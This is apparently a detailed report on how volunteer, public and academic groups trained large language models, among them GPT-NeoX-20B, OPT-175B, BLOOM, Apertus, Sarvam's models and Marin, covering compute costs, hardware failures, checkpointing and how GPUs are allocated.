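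A group in this position can still train a very large model if it uses very little text. Huawei and several Chinese research institutions did this with PanGu-α, which had about 200 billion parameters but was trained on only around 40 billion tokens. By the rule of six, it used about as much compute as GPT-NeoX-20B. Cottier is 90% confident that it was clearly less capable than GPT-3, though he could not tell whether its developers had run out of money or time, or had hit a technical fault.

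EleutherAI chose a better balance, partly by luck. It had meant to stop after one pass through the Pile, about 300 billion tokens, but the model was still improving, so the team began a second pass. In March 2022, researchers at Google's DeepMind published the Chinchilla study, which showed that most large models of the time had too many parameters for the amount of text they had seen. Its authors fitted a formula for a model's loss, or average prediction error, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens:

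loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

For GPT-3, the formula gives a loss of about 2.00. Cottier used it to estimate that the model reaching the same loss with the least compute would have 15 billion parameters and train on 1.17 trillion tokens. That would take about 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP, a third of GPT-3's compute, and EleutherAI's cluster could have done it in under five months. But the group would have needed about four times as much text as the Pile contained, and the formula came out two months after its training run ended. Equal loss also doesn't guarantee equal test scores. Even so, by this calculation the volunteers were much closer to having enough hardware for a model as good as GPT-3 than for a model as large as GPT-3.

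### OPT-175B

Meta's researchers published their replication in May 2022. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes a family of models in the same sizes as the GPT-3 family, up to 175 billion parameters. The researchers followed most of OpenAI's published settings and trained on 300 billion tokens. Part of their text came from the Pile, the EleutherAI volunteers' collection, which they found full of duplicates.

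Meta trained its largest model on 992 A100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each, twice as much as EleutherAI's had. Each GPU reached up to 147 teraFLOP/s. At that speed, the rule of six gives a training time of 25 days. Cottier puts it at 33 days, which matches eight operations per parameter instead of six, so Meta probably also recalculated intermediate results to save memory. He estimates that the final run cost $1.7 million, compared with about $12 million for the original GPT-3, mainly because the A100 offered much more computing for the money than the chip OpenAI used.

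The 33-day figure assumes that nothing goes wrong, and the run actually took about two months. Zhang and colleagues published their logbook with the model and summarised the failures in their paper. Hardware failures forced them to restart the run by hand at least 35 times. Each time they paused training, ran diagnostic tests to find the faulty servers, removed them and resumed from the last checkpoint. They estimate that the system restarted automatically at least another 70 times, which brings the total to a failure roughly every 14 hours. They replaced more than 100 servers. If each held the usual eight GPUs, the run used 124 at a time, so Meta needed nearly a second set, unless some of the same machines failed repeatedly.

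Training was also unstable. At times the model's loss shot up instead of falling, and the team had to restart from an earlier checkpoint with a lower learning rate. They tried other fixes during the run, including a simpler training method that soon stopped making progress. Zhang and colleagues put the final model's carbon emissions at 75 tons, and estimate that including experiments, smaller models and downtime roughly doubles the total.

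The model roughly matched GPT-3. Without worked examples, it did about as well on 10 of 16 standard tests and worse on three, and its results on the other three were too erratic to interpret. With a few worked examples, its average was somewhat below GPT-3's. It also produced toxic text more often, which the team attributed to the unmoderated Reddit discussions in its training data.

Anyone could download the versions with up to 66 billion parameters. People had to apply for the largest, and Meta accepted only researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry laboratories. The licence barred commercial use. Zhang and colleagues thought the technology was not ready for commercial use and wanted researchers to study its limitations first. Cottier estimated that about 1,000 people would qualify for access, with a plausible range of 200 to 3,000.

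EleutherAI's release had no such restrictions. Black and colleagues, who included Leahy, the person who had kept his copy of GPT-2 private in 2019, argue that competitors most needed to know that larger models work better, which OpenAI had already shown. They say the companies most eager to build stronger systems had better models of their own, so a public release would mainly help people with less money. They add that governments and corporations are much more likely than a random individual to do large-scale harm with such a model. CoreWeave's sponsorship terms required EleutherAI to publish in any case, whereas Meta had no sponsor.

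### Cottier's study of how such models spread

Cottier examined nine cases, including GPT-3 and these two projects, using published papers, correspondence with developers and his own estimates of cost, staff and time. His *Background for understanding the diffusion of large language models* defines a "GPT-3-like" model as one that uses all its parameters for every token and was trained with at least 10²³ FLOP on a reasonable amount of text for its size. GPT-NeoX-20B falls just short of this definition, but he included it as a serious attempt.

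He also searched for every model that met the definition by September 2022 and found 13. He is 85% confident that all of them came from AI companies with more than $10 million in capital, or from collaborations that included one. BLOOM, which a French public supercomputer made possible, was one of these collaborations.

Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models summary* names access to compute as the main obstacle to developing such models, followed by expertise in machine learning and engineering. It ranks publicity about GPT-3 as the factor that helped most, followed by sponsored compute and open-source training tools. Cottier considers sponsorship the most important factor for groups with few resources, but notes that in the West it had only helped them catch up with where the leading laboratories had been in 2020.

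His main evidence on compute is cost. Every successful developer needed between $1 million and $10 million for compute, and he estimates that it made up 87% of the combined bill for compute and salaries, with a 90% confidence interval of 64% to 98%. These figures don't show whether compute or talent was harder to get, because, as he acknowledges, a salary bill can be small while people with the right experience are nearly impossible to hire. His study is also built around published models, so it includes little evidence about groups that gave up before they started. DeepMind and Google had plenty of compute, and he concludes that they were held back mostly by not realising how useful such models would be.

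On expertise, Cottier relies largely on what practitioners told him. A former Google engineer said that companies have better engineers than universities, and that scaling up a model takes different skills from designing one. A researcher at an AI safety laboratory thought that the main problem for academics was hiring engineers to write the training software, a job that doesn't suit a doctoral student's career. Cottier also observes that only teams of ten or more had succeeded, with BLOOM as a possible exception. This is weaker evidence, because organisations that can afford the GPUs can usually afford ten people too.

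Compute and expertise are also partly interchangeable. Cottier expresses this in a simple model of a project's budget:

budget = Q × c × K × D ÷ U

Q is the number of arithmetic operations in the final run, and c is the list price per operation if the chips ran at full speed. For GPT-3 on rented A100s, Q × c comes to about $820,000. K is the project's total compute divided by that of the final run, D is the fraction of the list price that the group pays, and U is utilisation. He suggests that a leading laboratory might manage K = 2, D = 0.3 and U = 0.5, which gives about $1 million. Four people with modest experience might have K = 5, D = 0.63 and U = 0.3, which gives about $8.6 million. Roughly a factor of four in the difference comes from skill, which means fewer failed experiments and faster code, and the other factor of two comes from owning the chips instead of renting them. The inputs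 are guesses, but they show how a group that lacks expertise can appear to lack compute.

### How much of the difference was compute

The EleutherAI and Meta runs are unusually comparable because they used the same generation of chip, overlapped in time and were both attempts to replicate GPT-3. Counting recalculated work, Meta's run took about 5.6 times as much compute. It used 10.3 times as many GPUs, and each did 1.26 times as much work per second, but by Cottier's figure they trained for less than half as long. At EleutherAI's speed per GPU, Meta's 992 chips would still have finished in about 42 days instead of 33. EleutherAI's volunteers spent half as much on tests and preparation as on the final run, while Meta's total was about double that of its final run. On Cottier's measures of skill, the volunteers look much more like a professional laboratory than like his four beginners.

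Biderman told Cottier that the team had learned a lot from its smaller models and from researchers at the leading companies, but that it had done less testing than it should have and "probably got a bit lucky". Good speed on 96 GPUs also doesn't show that the team could have kept 992 running. At Meta's failure rate per GPU, a cluster of EleutherAI's size would fail about 13 times in 76 days, which volunteers can handle in the evenings. A run on 992 GPUs would have failed almost twice a day, and its training would probably have been less stable too. Cottier counts 11 people in Meta's core team, and Meta had already trained a 13-billion-parameter model. Black did most of the work on GPT-NeoX-20B, and Biderman was the next largest contributor.

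Black estimated a 40 to 50% chance that the team had the necessary skills and lacked only compute. Cottier found this overconfident, but his own view is unclear. In one part of his study he considers it "more than 20% likely" that the team would have succeeded by February 2022 with enough compute, and in another he is 65% confident that it could have. The comparison does show that compute was necessary, since even a highly skilled team could not have trained a 175-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens with 96 A100s in the 76 days that the run lasted. Nobody lent these volunteers a thousand GPUs, so it remains unknown whether that many would have been enough.

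CoreWeave's gift also didn't cover anyone's salary. After the release, Leahy left to found Conjecture, an AI safety company, partly because he had found that people won't do boring work unpaid. Gao and Wang joined OpenAI. Activity fell so far that the remaining members wondered whether the group was finished. EleutherAI later explained that it had been teaching people skills worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and then asking them to work for nothing. In the second half of 2022, Biderman began turning it into a non-profit research institute and helped its main contributors find funding to work there part-time.

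## Public supercomputers and subsidised GPUs: BLOOM, Apertus and Sarvam

EleutherAI's volunteers never found a sponsor with a thousand GPUs to spare. Some governments own at least that many, mostly for scientists who simulate things like climates and molecules. In March 2022, a month after GPT-NeoX-20B came out, an international collaboration began training BLOOM, a model slightly larger than GPT-3, on a French state supercomputer. In 2025, Swiss universities released Apertus, which had taken 17 times as much compute to train as BLOOM. India instead subsidises GPUs in private data centres, and the Indian company Sarvam trained its largest models on them.

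### BLOOM on Jean Zay

BigScience, the collaboration behind BLOOM, began in early 2021 with discussions between Thomas Wolf, Stéphane Requena and Pierre-François Lavallée. Wolf was a co-founder of Hugging Face, the company that runs the main website for sharing open models. Requena worked for GENCI, the French agency that owns the supercomputer Jean Zay, and Lavallée for IDRIS, the computing centre that runs it. GENCI then granted the project computing time worth about €3 million.

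Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022) report in *BLOOM* that the project started only after it had the grant. It began with Hugging Face and French researchers in natural language processing, but soon opened to outsiders. More than 1,200 people from 38 countries registered, the largest group from the United States. French public money therefore paid to train a model whose makers were largely foreign, although the project needed French partners to get the grant.

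The paper lists Requena and Lavallée as engineering contributors. BigScience had the support of the supercomputer's owner and operator from the start, whereas most applicants for supercomputer time send a proposal to people they have never worked with.

BigScience trained BLOOM on 384 A100 GPUs in 48 servers of eight, and kept four more servers in reserve. EleutherAI had a quarter as many GPUs, each with half the memory. The BLOOM run took about three and a half months and used 1,082,990 GPU-hours, which would have taken more than 15 months on EleutherAI's cluster. At Google Cloud's 2022 list price of $2.93 per GPU-hour, the run would have cost about $3.2 million.

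BLOOM has 176 billion parameters, and the team trained it on 366 billion tokens. At six FLOP per parameter per token, training took 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP, 23% more than GPT-3.

The grant would have been much less useful on older chips. In early experiments, the team tried to train a model with 104 billion parameters on V100s, the generation before the A100, but training failed and couldn't be recovered. Le Scao and colleagues suspect the number format was the cause. To save time and memory, developers do most of the arithmetic with 16-bit numbers, and the usual 16-bit format on the V100 can't represent anything above about 65,000. A larger result overflows and spoils the calculations that depend on it. The A100 also supports bfloat16, which has less precision but covers the same range as 32-bit numbers. In the final run, which used bfloat16, the loss jumped only once, and the model quickly recovered.

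Because of the failed experiments, the team added a step near the network's input that rescales the numbers to make training more stable. In tests on smaller models, this step slightly worsened performance on tasks given without examples. The team kept it anyway, which was sensible because the grant covered only one full-size run. They later thought that bfloat16 might have made the step unnecessary.

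Hardware failures caused little disruption. One or two GPUs failed each week, but spare servers took over automatically, and the team saved a checkpoint every three hours, so each failure lost at most three hours of work. A software fault and full disks each stopped training for 5 to 10 hours. Meta's run for OPT-175B restarted about 105 times in two months on 992 GPUs, equivalent to roughly five restarts a week on a cluster the size of BigScience's. Le Scao and colleagues note that their run needed less human intervention than Meta's. BLOOM's newer number format is probably part of the reason, since researchers have blamed the older one for many of the instabilities in OPT and similar models.

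BLOOM was the size of GPT-3 but not an exact copy, because BigScience wanted a multilingual model. It collected 1.61 terabytes of text in 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages. Only about 30% of this was English, so BLOOM was trained on perhaps 110 billion tokens of English, while over 90% of GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens were English. On the English tests in HELM, a benchmark suite from Stanford University, BLOOM was roughly as accurate as the original GPT-3 and less accurate than OPT-175B. That is respectable given that BLOOM was trained on well under half as much English as GPT-3, but a user who needed only English had little reason to prefer it.

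BigScience then trained BLOOM further on examples of 16 kinds of task in 46 languages, producing BLOOMZ, which was better at following instructions. Anyone could download both models under a licence that forbids certain harmful uses, whereas Meta gave OPT-175B only to approved researchers. BigScience never trained a successor of this size.

### Running one long job on a shared machine

The Swiss supercomputer Alps has 10,752 GH200s in 2,688 servers, 28 times as many GPUs as BigScience used. Researchers on a machine like this normally request a number of servers for a set time, then wait in a queue. A program called a scheduler starts each job when enough servers are free and stops it when its time is up, even if it hasn't finished. This works well for hundreds of medium-sized projects, but a three-month job on 4,096 GPUs would wait a very long time to start, and the scheduler would stop it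 long before it finished.

CSCS, the centre that runs Alps, solved part of this problem by dividing the machine in software. Coles and colleagues describe how each field gets its own platform, which looks like a separate machine to its users. During the Apertus run, about 1,500 servers with 6,000 GPUs formed a platform for machine learning. Engineers could change the software there without disturbing the weather forecasters on another platform, and could postpone updates that might have interrupted the training.

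Only a label on each server determines which platform it belongs to, so staff can move servers between platforms by changing labels. They did this by hand during the Apertus run to speed up training and meet the release deadline, which temporarily left other Alps users with fewer servers.

Within the machine-learning platform, CSCS set up a separate queue for very large jobs. It contained more servers than the training needed, so a spare was always ready when one broke. CSCS also raised the time limit to 48 hours. Even so, a 90-day run takes at least 45 jobs in a row, and the team automated the handover between them:

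- Once a job had started properly, it added the next one to the queue. The scheduler allowed only one job with that name to run at a time, so the next one had to wait.
- A few minutes before the time limit, the scheduler sent the running job a warning. The job saved a checkpoint and stopped.
- The next job started, loaded the checkpoint and continued.

### What the engineers had to fix

CSCS had run each part of this system before, but never all of them at full load for months. Many faults appeared only then.

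One problem involved the memory of the GH200, which joins an ordinary processor and a GPU so that each can use the other's memory. Linux keeps copies of recently used files in whatever memory is free, and on Alps it sometimes put them in the GPU's memory and failed to remove them when the training needed the space. Jobs then ran out of memory on a few servers, which varied each time. Until Nvidia fixed its driver, the engineers cleared these copies before every job and rejected any server with less than 90% of its GPU memory available.

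Another fault, in Linux itself, often crashed servers during long jobs. Linux developers had released a fix in 2022, but the newest version that CSCS had approved for Alps in 2025 still lacked it. Supercomputing centres are slow to update because researchers in many fields depend on the same software, so the engineers wrote their own workaround.

Some of the trouble affected people outside the project. To exclude websites whose owners object to AI training, the researchers requested a small permissions file from a great many sites at once. CSCS's internet connection is so fast that the traffic looked like an attack to some internet providers. If they had blocked the centre's addresses, scientists in every field would have lost access to outside services. Converting the text into tokens took only about 60 server-hours but overloaded the shared storage enough to slow down other users.

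CSCS engineers also worked on the model's code, help that a grant of GPU-hours alone would not have provided. The researchers had designed a new activation function, a small calculation that the network repeats throughout its layers. With some software versions, it stopped the training program from starting. The engineers rewrote the function for the GPU and then made their version about 20% faster.

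The time pressure also caused problems. Late in the run, the team tried training with 8-bit numbers, which raised the speed by about 26%. After some 300 billion tokens the loss rose sharply, so they returned to an earlier checkpoint and to 16-bit numbers. The 70-billion-parameter model also improved less than expected in the last phase of training, when developers lower the learning rate and scores usually jump. According to *Apertus*, the learning rate was probably too low from the start, and the tight schedule left no time to test other values at full scale.

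The universities did not pay for the run by the hour. The main run took 6 million GPU-hours, which would cost about $18 million at the $3 per GPU-hour Karpathy paid for H100s in January 2026. That is six times the value of the BigScience grant. The GPUs used an estimated 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity, all from hydropower.

### How good Apertus is

*Apertus* describes its model as the leading fully open model at the time of release. The report's test scores support this for some languages and tasks but not in general. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before post-training. Of the models listed, only Apertus and Olmo 2 are fully open.

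| Test | Apertus 70B | Olmo 2 32B | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General language understanding (average of six tests) | 67.5 | 67.7 | 67.3 | 69.8 |
| XCOPA (cause and effect, several languages) | 69.8 | 60.1 | 66.7 | 68.2 |
| Factual knowledge (average of seven tests) | 58.9 | 62.0 | 66.7 | 72.5 |
| INCLUDE (regional knowledge, 44 languages) | 57.0 | 50.6 | 64.1 | 69.7 |
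| SwitzerlandQA (knowledge of Switzerland) | 60.2 | 62.4 | 68.6 | 72.7 |

Apertus is strong in languages other than English. It has the best XCOPA score of any model in the comparison and is clearly ahead of Olmo 2 on INCLUDE. However, it trails an Olmo model less than half its size in factual knowledge. It even trails that model on questions about Switzerland that the Apertus team wrote and asked in English and the four Swiss national languages. The small 8-billion-parameter Apertus did better on those questions than the large one.

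Llama 3.1 70B is the most informative comparison for compute. It has the same number of parameters as Apertus 70B, and Meta trained it on about the same number of tokens, so the two training runs took nearly equal compute. Llama still scores eight points higher on factual knowledge, so the difference must come from the training text, the settings or the experiments before the run.

The Swiss team chose its text under stricter rules. About 40% of the text was in languages other than English, and it covered 1,811 languages in all. The team also removed every site that had opted out of AI training by January 2025, even from copies of the web made years earlier. This removed only about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the rest, though the lost sites may have been better than average. Meta could also do many more trial runs, which can lead to improvements such as a better learning rate.

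The gap widens after post-training. On MMLU, a test of school and university subjects, the version of Apertus that follows instructions scored 69.6%, compared with 87.5% for Llama 3.3 70B. Companies learn where their models fail from the millions of people who use their chatbots, an advantage that a supercomputer can't provide. The Apertus team has only begun to collect such feedback. Since September 2026, users of Lumo, an assistant from the Swiss company Proton, have been able to choose Apertus and agree to share their conversations anonymously with the researchers, according to Blick's *Apertus 2.0*.

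Within weeks of its release, some users called Apertus unusable and said it failed at the simplest questions, according to Swissinfo's *Das Schweizer KI-Modell Apertus nach einem Jahr*. Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads the Apertus community, replies that the team never meant to compete with ChatGPT and wanted to build a base for others to adapt. After a year, people had downloaded Apertus more than four million times, but this is a poor measure of use because one person or program can download a model many times. Lavrovsky knows of at least 70 outside deployments and more than a hundred adapted versions, including one for South-East Asian languages from Singapore's SEA-LION project.

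In June 2026 the Swiss team released Apertus Mini, a set of 16 small models, and in July it released Apertus 1.5, which can also process images and audio and reason in several steps. The team is already training Apertus 2.0 on thousands of GPUs at Alps and plans to release it in early 2027, followed by an improved version at the end of that year. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, told a conference in Zurich that the effort is justified because Switzerland can't count on access to foreign AI. Blick gives the example of Anthropic, which blocked its Claude models in June 2026 because of American export controls.

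European groups have also trained smaller models on other public supercomputers. A group of universities and companies trained EuroLLM on MareNostrum 5 in Barcelona, and a German consortium trained Teuken-7B at the Jülich research centre. Teuken covers all 24 official languages of the European Union (Ahmed, Deb and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Democratized Academic LLM Hosting*). On six tests of knowledge and common sense in the Apertus report, Teuken averages 48.9% and the 9-billion-parameter EuroLLM 53.8%. Even the 8-billion-parameter version of Apertus, which is similar in size to both, averages 58.8%.

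### Sarvam and the IndiaAI Mission

France and Switzerland trained their models on machines that the state or its universities already owned. India had too few suitable GPUs to do the same. Under the IndiaAI Mission, which has a budget of more than ₹10,000 crore (a little over $1 billion), the government asks private data-centre companies to bid to supply GPUs, then pays part of the users' bills.

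The scheme's first target was 10,000 GPUs. Business Standard reported that by June 2026 it offered more than 38,000, at around ₹65 (roughly 70 US cents) per GPU-hour. That is less than a quarter of what Karpathy paid per hour for an H100, but many of the scheme's GPUs are less powerful, so the difference in value is somewhat smaller. Abhijeet Kate, co-founder of the consultancy digiCloud Solutions, says the government's vouchers typically cover 40 to 60% of the cost. If users pay ₹65 after the subsidy, the supplier receives between ₹108 and ₹163 per GPU-hour.

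Sarvam used the scheme to train two models from scratch, with 30 and 105 billion parameters, on H100s owned by Yotta, an Indian data-centre company. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) sorts Indian models into three tiers by how much of the work was done in India, and places both in the highest. Models in that tier must come from an Indian organisation that trained them from scratch, on hardware in India or under Indian control, with a significant share of Indian data. The lowest tier includes Varya, a video model that the company Avataar AI adapted from one of Alibaba's.

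The new models were a large step for Sarvam. Its earlier ones, listed in *Rethinking Indic AI from a Lens of Cultural Heritage Preservation* (2026), include Sarvam-1, a 2-billion-parameter model from 2024, and the more capable Sarvam-M from 2025. The company made Sarvam-M by further training Mistral Small, a model from the French company Mistral. Most Indian start-ups still adapt existing models in this way. Kanishk Agrawal, chief technology officer of the IT company Judge Group India, told Business Standard that training a large model from scratch is impractical for many of them because of the compute and data required.

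Sarvam published the weights of both models but trained them on data it collected itself, so they are open-weight rather than fully open. The Indian scheme aims to build national capability, and neither the subsidy nor the price depends on full openness.

### Whether to concentrate the GPUs or spread them

Start-ups, universities, researchers and government bodies apply for GPUs through an online portal. Administrators check whether the applicant is eligible, how many hours it wants and how much subsidy it needs, and examine large requests more closely. A separate call for proposals in 2025, for companies that want to build large models, favoured models that use Indian data and suit India's languages and society.

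Hari Balaji, a partner at the consultancy EY India, wants the government to give most of the GPUs to a few strong applicants, such as leading start-ups and groups of universities, because he argues that frontier models gain disproportionately from scale. Simple arithmetic supports this for pretraining. If 1,000 groups shared the scheme's 38,000 GPUs equally, each would have 38. Even if all 38 were H100s, a group would need eight months to train a model like GPT-3, which is six years old. A training run like that of Apertus takes 4,096 GPUs, about 11% of the total, so India could support only a handful of such runs at a time.

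Omprakash Subbarao, who heads the research and development arm of the Indian Institute of Science, proposes a basic compute allocation, with very little paperwork, for researchers who work on Indian languages or AI safety. Start-ups whose products serve the public would also get a first allocation, and more if they showed results. He worries that a first-come, first-served system rewards institutions that are good at writing proposals. Google's informal TPU scheme similarly favoured people who knew to ask for access.

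The two proposals conflict less than they seem to, because most applicants don't want to train large models. Kate estimates that over 60% of the start-ups that apply want GPUs for inference (running a finished model for customers) and that another quarter want to fine-tune a model. Yet training uses around 80% of the GPU-hours, so a small number of users already consume most of the compute. The government could therefore give hundreds of small groups a basic allocation without taking much from the large ones. The proposals conflict more over the best chips. According to Subbarao, a large part of the scheme's GPUs suit inference better than frontier training, so everyone who wants to train competes for the rest.

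Ram Kumar Kakani, vice-chancellor of RV University in Bengaluru, told Mint that academia has received a very small share of both the GPU use and the subsidies. He suggests attaching a fixed number of GPU-hours to every project that the national research foundation funds. Scientists would then apply once for both money and compute, instead of winning a grant and finding that they have no hardware for the research.

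Universities are pooling their GPUs or buying their own. Cochin University of Science and Technology rents out time on its 24 A100s to other institutions. The Manipal Institute of Technology in Bengaluru has eight GPUs for all its students and researchers. The Indian Institute of Technology in Kanpur plans a computing centre for ₹200 crore, or ₹2 billion.

Buying GPUs makes little sense on price alone. An H100 costs at least ₹25.5 lakh (₹2.55 million) in India, excluding electricity, cooling and staff. The same money would pay for four and a half years of uninterrupted use at ₹65 an hour. Universities still want to buy, which suggests that their main difficulty is getting GPUs when they need them and keeping them. Mint reports that they ask above all for more predictable access.

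Companies have the same complaint. Kate says the scheme caps leases at seven days, which is risky even for fine-tuning because a user may lose the GPUs before the job is done. A seven-day lease on 4,096 GPUs provides 688,000 GPU-hours, so a run like that of Apertus would need nine consecutive leases. Large pretraining projects need longer commitments, and Subbarao wants the government to make them for several years at a time. He also points to past failures of AIRAWAT, an Indian state supercomputer for AI, and says that running such machines reliably is harder than building them, which the Swiss experience supports.

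He thinks text in Indian languages is in short supply, as well as GPUs. He told Business Standard that "50,000 H100s will not save you" without enough of it. Nearly half of the mission's budget goes to compute and only a small part to datasets. BigScience and the Apertus team could draw on large public collections of web text, but these contain far less Hindi or Tamil than English.

### Who gets a second run

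BigScience's grant covered one project, and GENCI had no obligation to renew it. The collaboration was a temporary workshop with no permanent staff to apply again, and its members took what they had learned to other projects. This arrangement worked well for showing that a public machine could train a model of GPT-3's size, but it was a poor way to keep a model up to date, and BLOOM soon fell behind newer models.

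Sarvam is a company with investors and customers, so it can plan beyond a single allocation. But its next large model depends on another favourable government decision, a budget that Subbarao describes as volatile, and private suppliers that could earn more from other customers if GPU prices rise.

The Apertus team has the most secure position of the three. ETH Zurich, one of the two universities behind the model, also runs CSCS, and the centre's director is among the project's advisers. The people who want the GPUs and those who allocate them largely belong to the same institution, so the team can publish a release schedule up to the end of 2027. Outsiders, such as a Swiss start-up or a foreign university, have no comparable access and could not ask CSCS to move a thousand servers for them, even if they had a better idea for a model.

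Schlag says Apertus 2.0 will be the largest model the team can train on its own infrastructure. If CSCS closed Alps to every other user and ran all 10,752 GPUs for 90 days at the per-GPU speed of the first Apertus run, it would get about 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta used about one and a half times as much for Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in 2024.

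## Marin: from spare Google chips to a 535-billion-parameter run

The Apertus team could plan years ahead because its university ran the supercomputer. Marin, which David Hall and Percy Liang started at Stanford University in 2024, had no machine of its own. It trained its early models on TPUs that Google lent it through the TPU Research Cloud, the free program that Connor Leahy had used in 2019. Marin changed its plans whenever the supply of chips changed.

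Marin plans its experiments in public discussions on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and shows the training loss live, whereas most fully open projects publish their code and data when the model is finished. Outsiders therefore see Marin's failures as they happen. When one run became unstable, some told the team it was doomed, while others thought the loss curves looked acceptable.

Marin first aimed to train a fully open model as good as Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The team settled on about 8 billion parameters because it lacked the reserved capacity to train a larger model for long enough. Training began on two slices of 256 v5e chips each. When Google offered a v4-2048 slice, which has 2,048 cores on 1,024 chips, the team moved to it at once and tripled the batch (the amount of text the model processes before each update) to keep the new chips busy.

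The length of the run also depended on the hardware. After 3.78 trillion tokens, the team began lowering the learning rate to finish the run. It then learned it had more time on the chips, so it raised the rate again and continued to 12.75 trillion tokens. By the rule of six, the run took 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP, about twice the compute of GPT-3. The finished model beat Llama 3.1 8B on 14 of 19 tests.

### What happens when the provider takes chips back

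Reserved slices were not always available, and Marin also relied heavily on preemptible TPUs to keep costs down. Because the chips work in step, losing one machine can stop an entire training run. Google's *We terminated a TPU mid-training and it recovered in seconds* describes the usual sequence:

- One machine disappears, and the others wait for data that never arrives.
- A time limit passes, and the training program stops on every machine.
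- A scheduler finds a replacement machine and starts the whole job again.
- The programs reconnect to the chips, load the last checkpoint and repeat every step since then.

Hardware failures have the same effect, but a few spare servers, like those BigScience kept for BLOOM, can replace the failed ones. Preemption happens because the provider has run out of spare chips, so there may be no replacement for days.

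Frequent checkpoints reduce the work lost in an interruption, but saving them also takes time. Suppose that a save takes s minutes, that the run saves every T minutes, and that interruptions come every M minutes on average. The share of time lost is then roughly:

lost share ≈ s / T + T / (2M)

The first term is the time spent saving. The second is the repeated work: an interruption comes, on average, halfway between two checkpoints, so it destroys T/2 minutes of training. The total is lowest when the two terms are equal, which gives a square-root rule that John W. Young published in 1974:

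T = √(2 × s × M)

If a save takes one minute and interruptions come every eight hours (480 minutes), the best interval between saves is √960, or about 31 minutes. The run then loses about 6.5% of its time, half to saving and half to repeated work. Saving every five minutes would waste about 20% of the time, and saving every four hours about 25%. If interruptions became four times as frequent, the best interval would halve to about 15 minutes and the loss would double to 13%.

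Restarting takes additional time, which doesn't depend on the interval. At ten minutes per restart, this adds about 2% in the example. The rule also assumes that interruptions come at random, but preemptions may cluster when paying customers want many chips.

Users of Google's free scheme have to pay to store checkpoints. Marin's 8B run stored each parameter and Adam's two running averages as 32-bit numbers, for a total of 12 bytes per parameter, so a full checkpoint was about 96 gigabytes. The team saved temporary checkpoints often and deleted each one when a newer one was ready. It kept a permanent copy only every 20,000 steps.

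Newer software shortens the restart. In Google's demonstration of "elastic" training, a single program on an ordinary computer controls all the TPUs and keeps running when a TPU machine fails. When the engineers deliberately shut down a machine, training resumed in less than two minutes. Most of that time was spent waiting for a replacement, so the software doesn't help if none is available.

Marin dealt with that problem by continuing with fewer chips. It used Google's Multislice tool, which joins separate slices into one training system. According to Google's *Stanford’s Marin foundation model*, Marin's software could add or remove slices during a run and recover when Google took one back.

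### The 32-billion-parameter run of 2025

In June 2025, between two reservations, Marin used spare v5p chips to start training a 32-billion-parameter model. University teams shrink over the summer, and Marin was down to one full-time engineer, with occasional help from doctoral students.

The run began on four preemptible v5p-512 slices of 256 chips each. The table is based on Marin's record of the hardware changes. Batch size is the number of 4,096-token passages, and the last two columns are calculated from the other figures.

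| From step | Hardware | Batch | Passages per chip | Tokens trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 preemptible v5p-512 slices (1,024 chips) | 8,192 | 8 | 0.62 trillion |
| 18,500 | 3 preemptible v5p-512 slices (768 chips) | 7,680 | 10 | 0.08 trillion |
| 21,010 | 1 reserved v4-2048 slice (1,024 chips) | 8,192 | 8 | 5.74 trillion |

The team changed the batch size because each slice must process an equal share. A batch of 8,192 passages divides evenly among four slices but not three, so the team reduced it to 7,680, which gave each slice 2,560 passages and each chip ten. When the supply of spare v5p chips became unreliable, the team moved the run to the reserved slice and went back to 8,192.

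A 6% smaller batch for 2,510 steps probably made no difference to the model, but the loss of speed mattered more. A v5p chip peaks at 459 teraFLOP/s and a v4 chip at 275, so the reserved v4 slice was about 40% slower than the original four v5p slices and 20% slower than the remaining three. The v4 chips also have about a third as much memory, so the team had to move some intermediate results off the chips. The team accepted the slower hardware because it could rely on keeping the reserved slice.

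The model trained on 6.44 trillion tokens in total, which took about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or four times GPT-3's compute. Preemptible chips processed only 11% of those tokens, so the project provides little evidence about whether a small team could train such a model on spare capacity alone.

Marin's members have given different accounts of training on preemptible chips. Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025), which the team wrote for its sponsor's blog, calls the TPUs completely reliable and the preemptions easy to recover from. Hall's *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026) recalls that one employee was not enough to look after a large run on preemptible chips and improvised infrastructure. Both can be true, since software may recover from most interruptions and leave the rest for someone to fix. But the later account is more useful to a group planning a similar run, because Hall no longer had a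 reason to advertise TPUs.

### Problems the hardware did not cause

The most serious problem was jumps in the loss. They had been more frequent than in the 8B run from the start, but the loss had always recovered. Around step 80,000, nearly 60,000 steps after the last hardware change, to the v4 slice, the jumps became too severe for training to continue.

The team had already limited the size of the model's corrections and skipped steps that looked abnormal. It now rebuilt the training method's record of past corrections, then tried a different method called Muon. Each change helped briefly at best.

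A small change to the model's design, called QK-Norm, provided a lasting fix. A language model calculates which earlier words matter for the current one by comparing two lists of numbers, called queries and keys. If these numbers grow too large, the results become extreme and training can go wrong. QK-Norm rescales both lists before they are compared. When the team added it to the partly trained model, the loss rose at first but recovered within about 10 billion tokens. The jumps then stopped, even though training continued on the same chips.

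Marin had considered QK-Norm but left it out because its 8B model and a trial with 70 billion parameters had both been stable without it. Hall also admits that the team guessed the training settings when it launched the run. Relying on spare TPUs that could become unavailable at any time may have encouraged this, by giving the team a reason to start immediately instead of spending weeks on tests.

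Marin discarded its first attempt at the final phase of training because of faults in the data. One was that the training text contained questions from GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Such a leak would normally raise a model's score, but Marin's model scored about 22 points below the weakest model in the comparison. The leaked questions were laid out differently from the test, and the model had learned to assign a low probability to the test's own layout. The team had already changed its software to exclude the file containing the questions, but an older copy remained on the cluster.

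Repeating the phase with better mathematics text and a better shuffle raised the GSM8K score from 54.7 to 69.1. At 50% utilisation, the repeat would have taken the v4 slice about 17 days. The reservation let the team correct its mistake without looking for new hardware.

### How good the 32B model is

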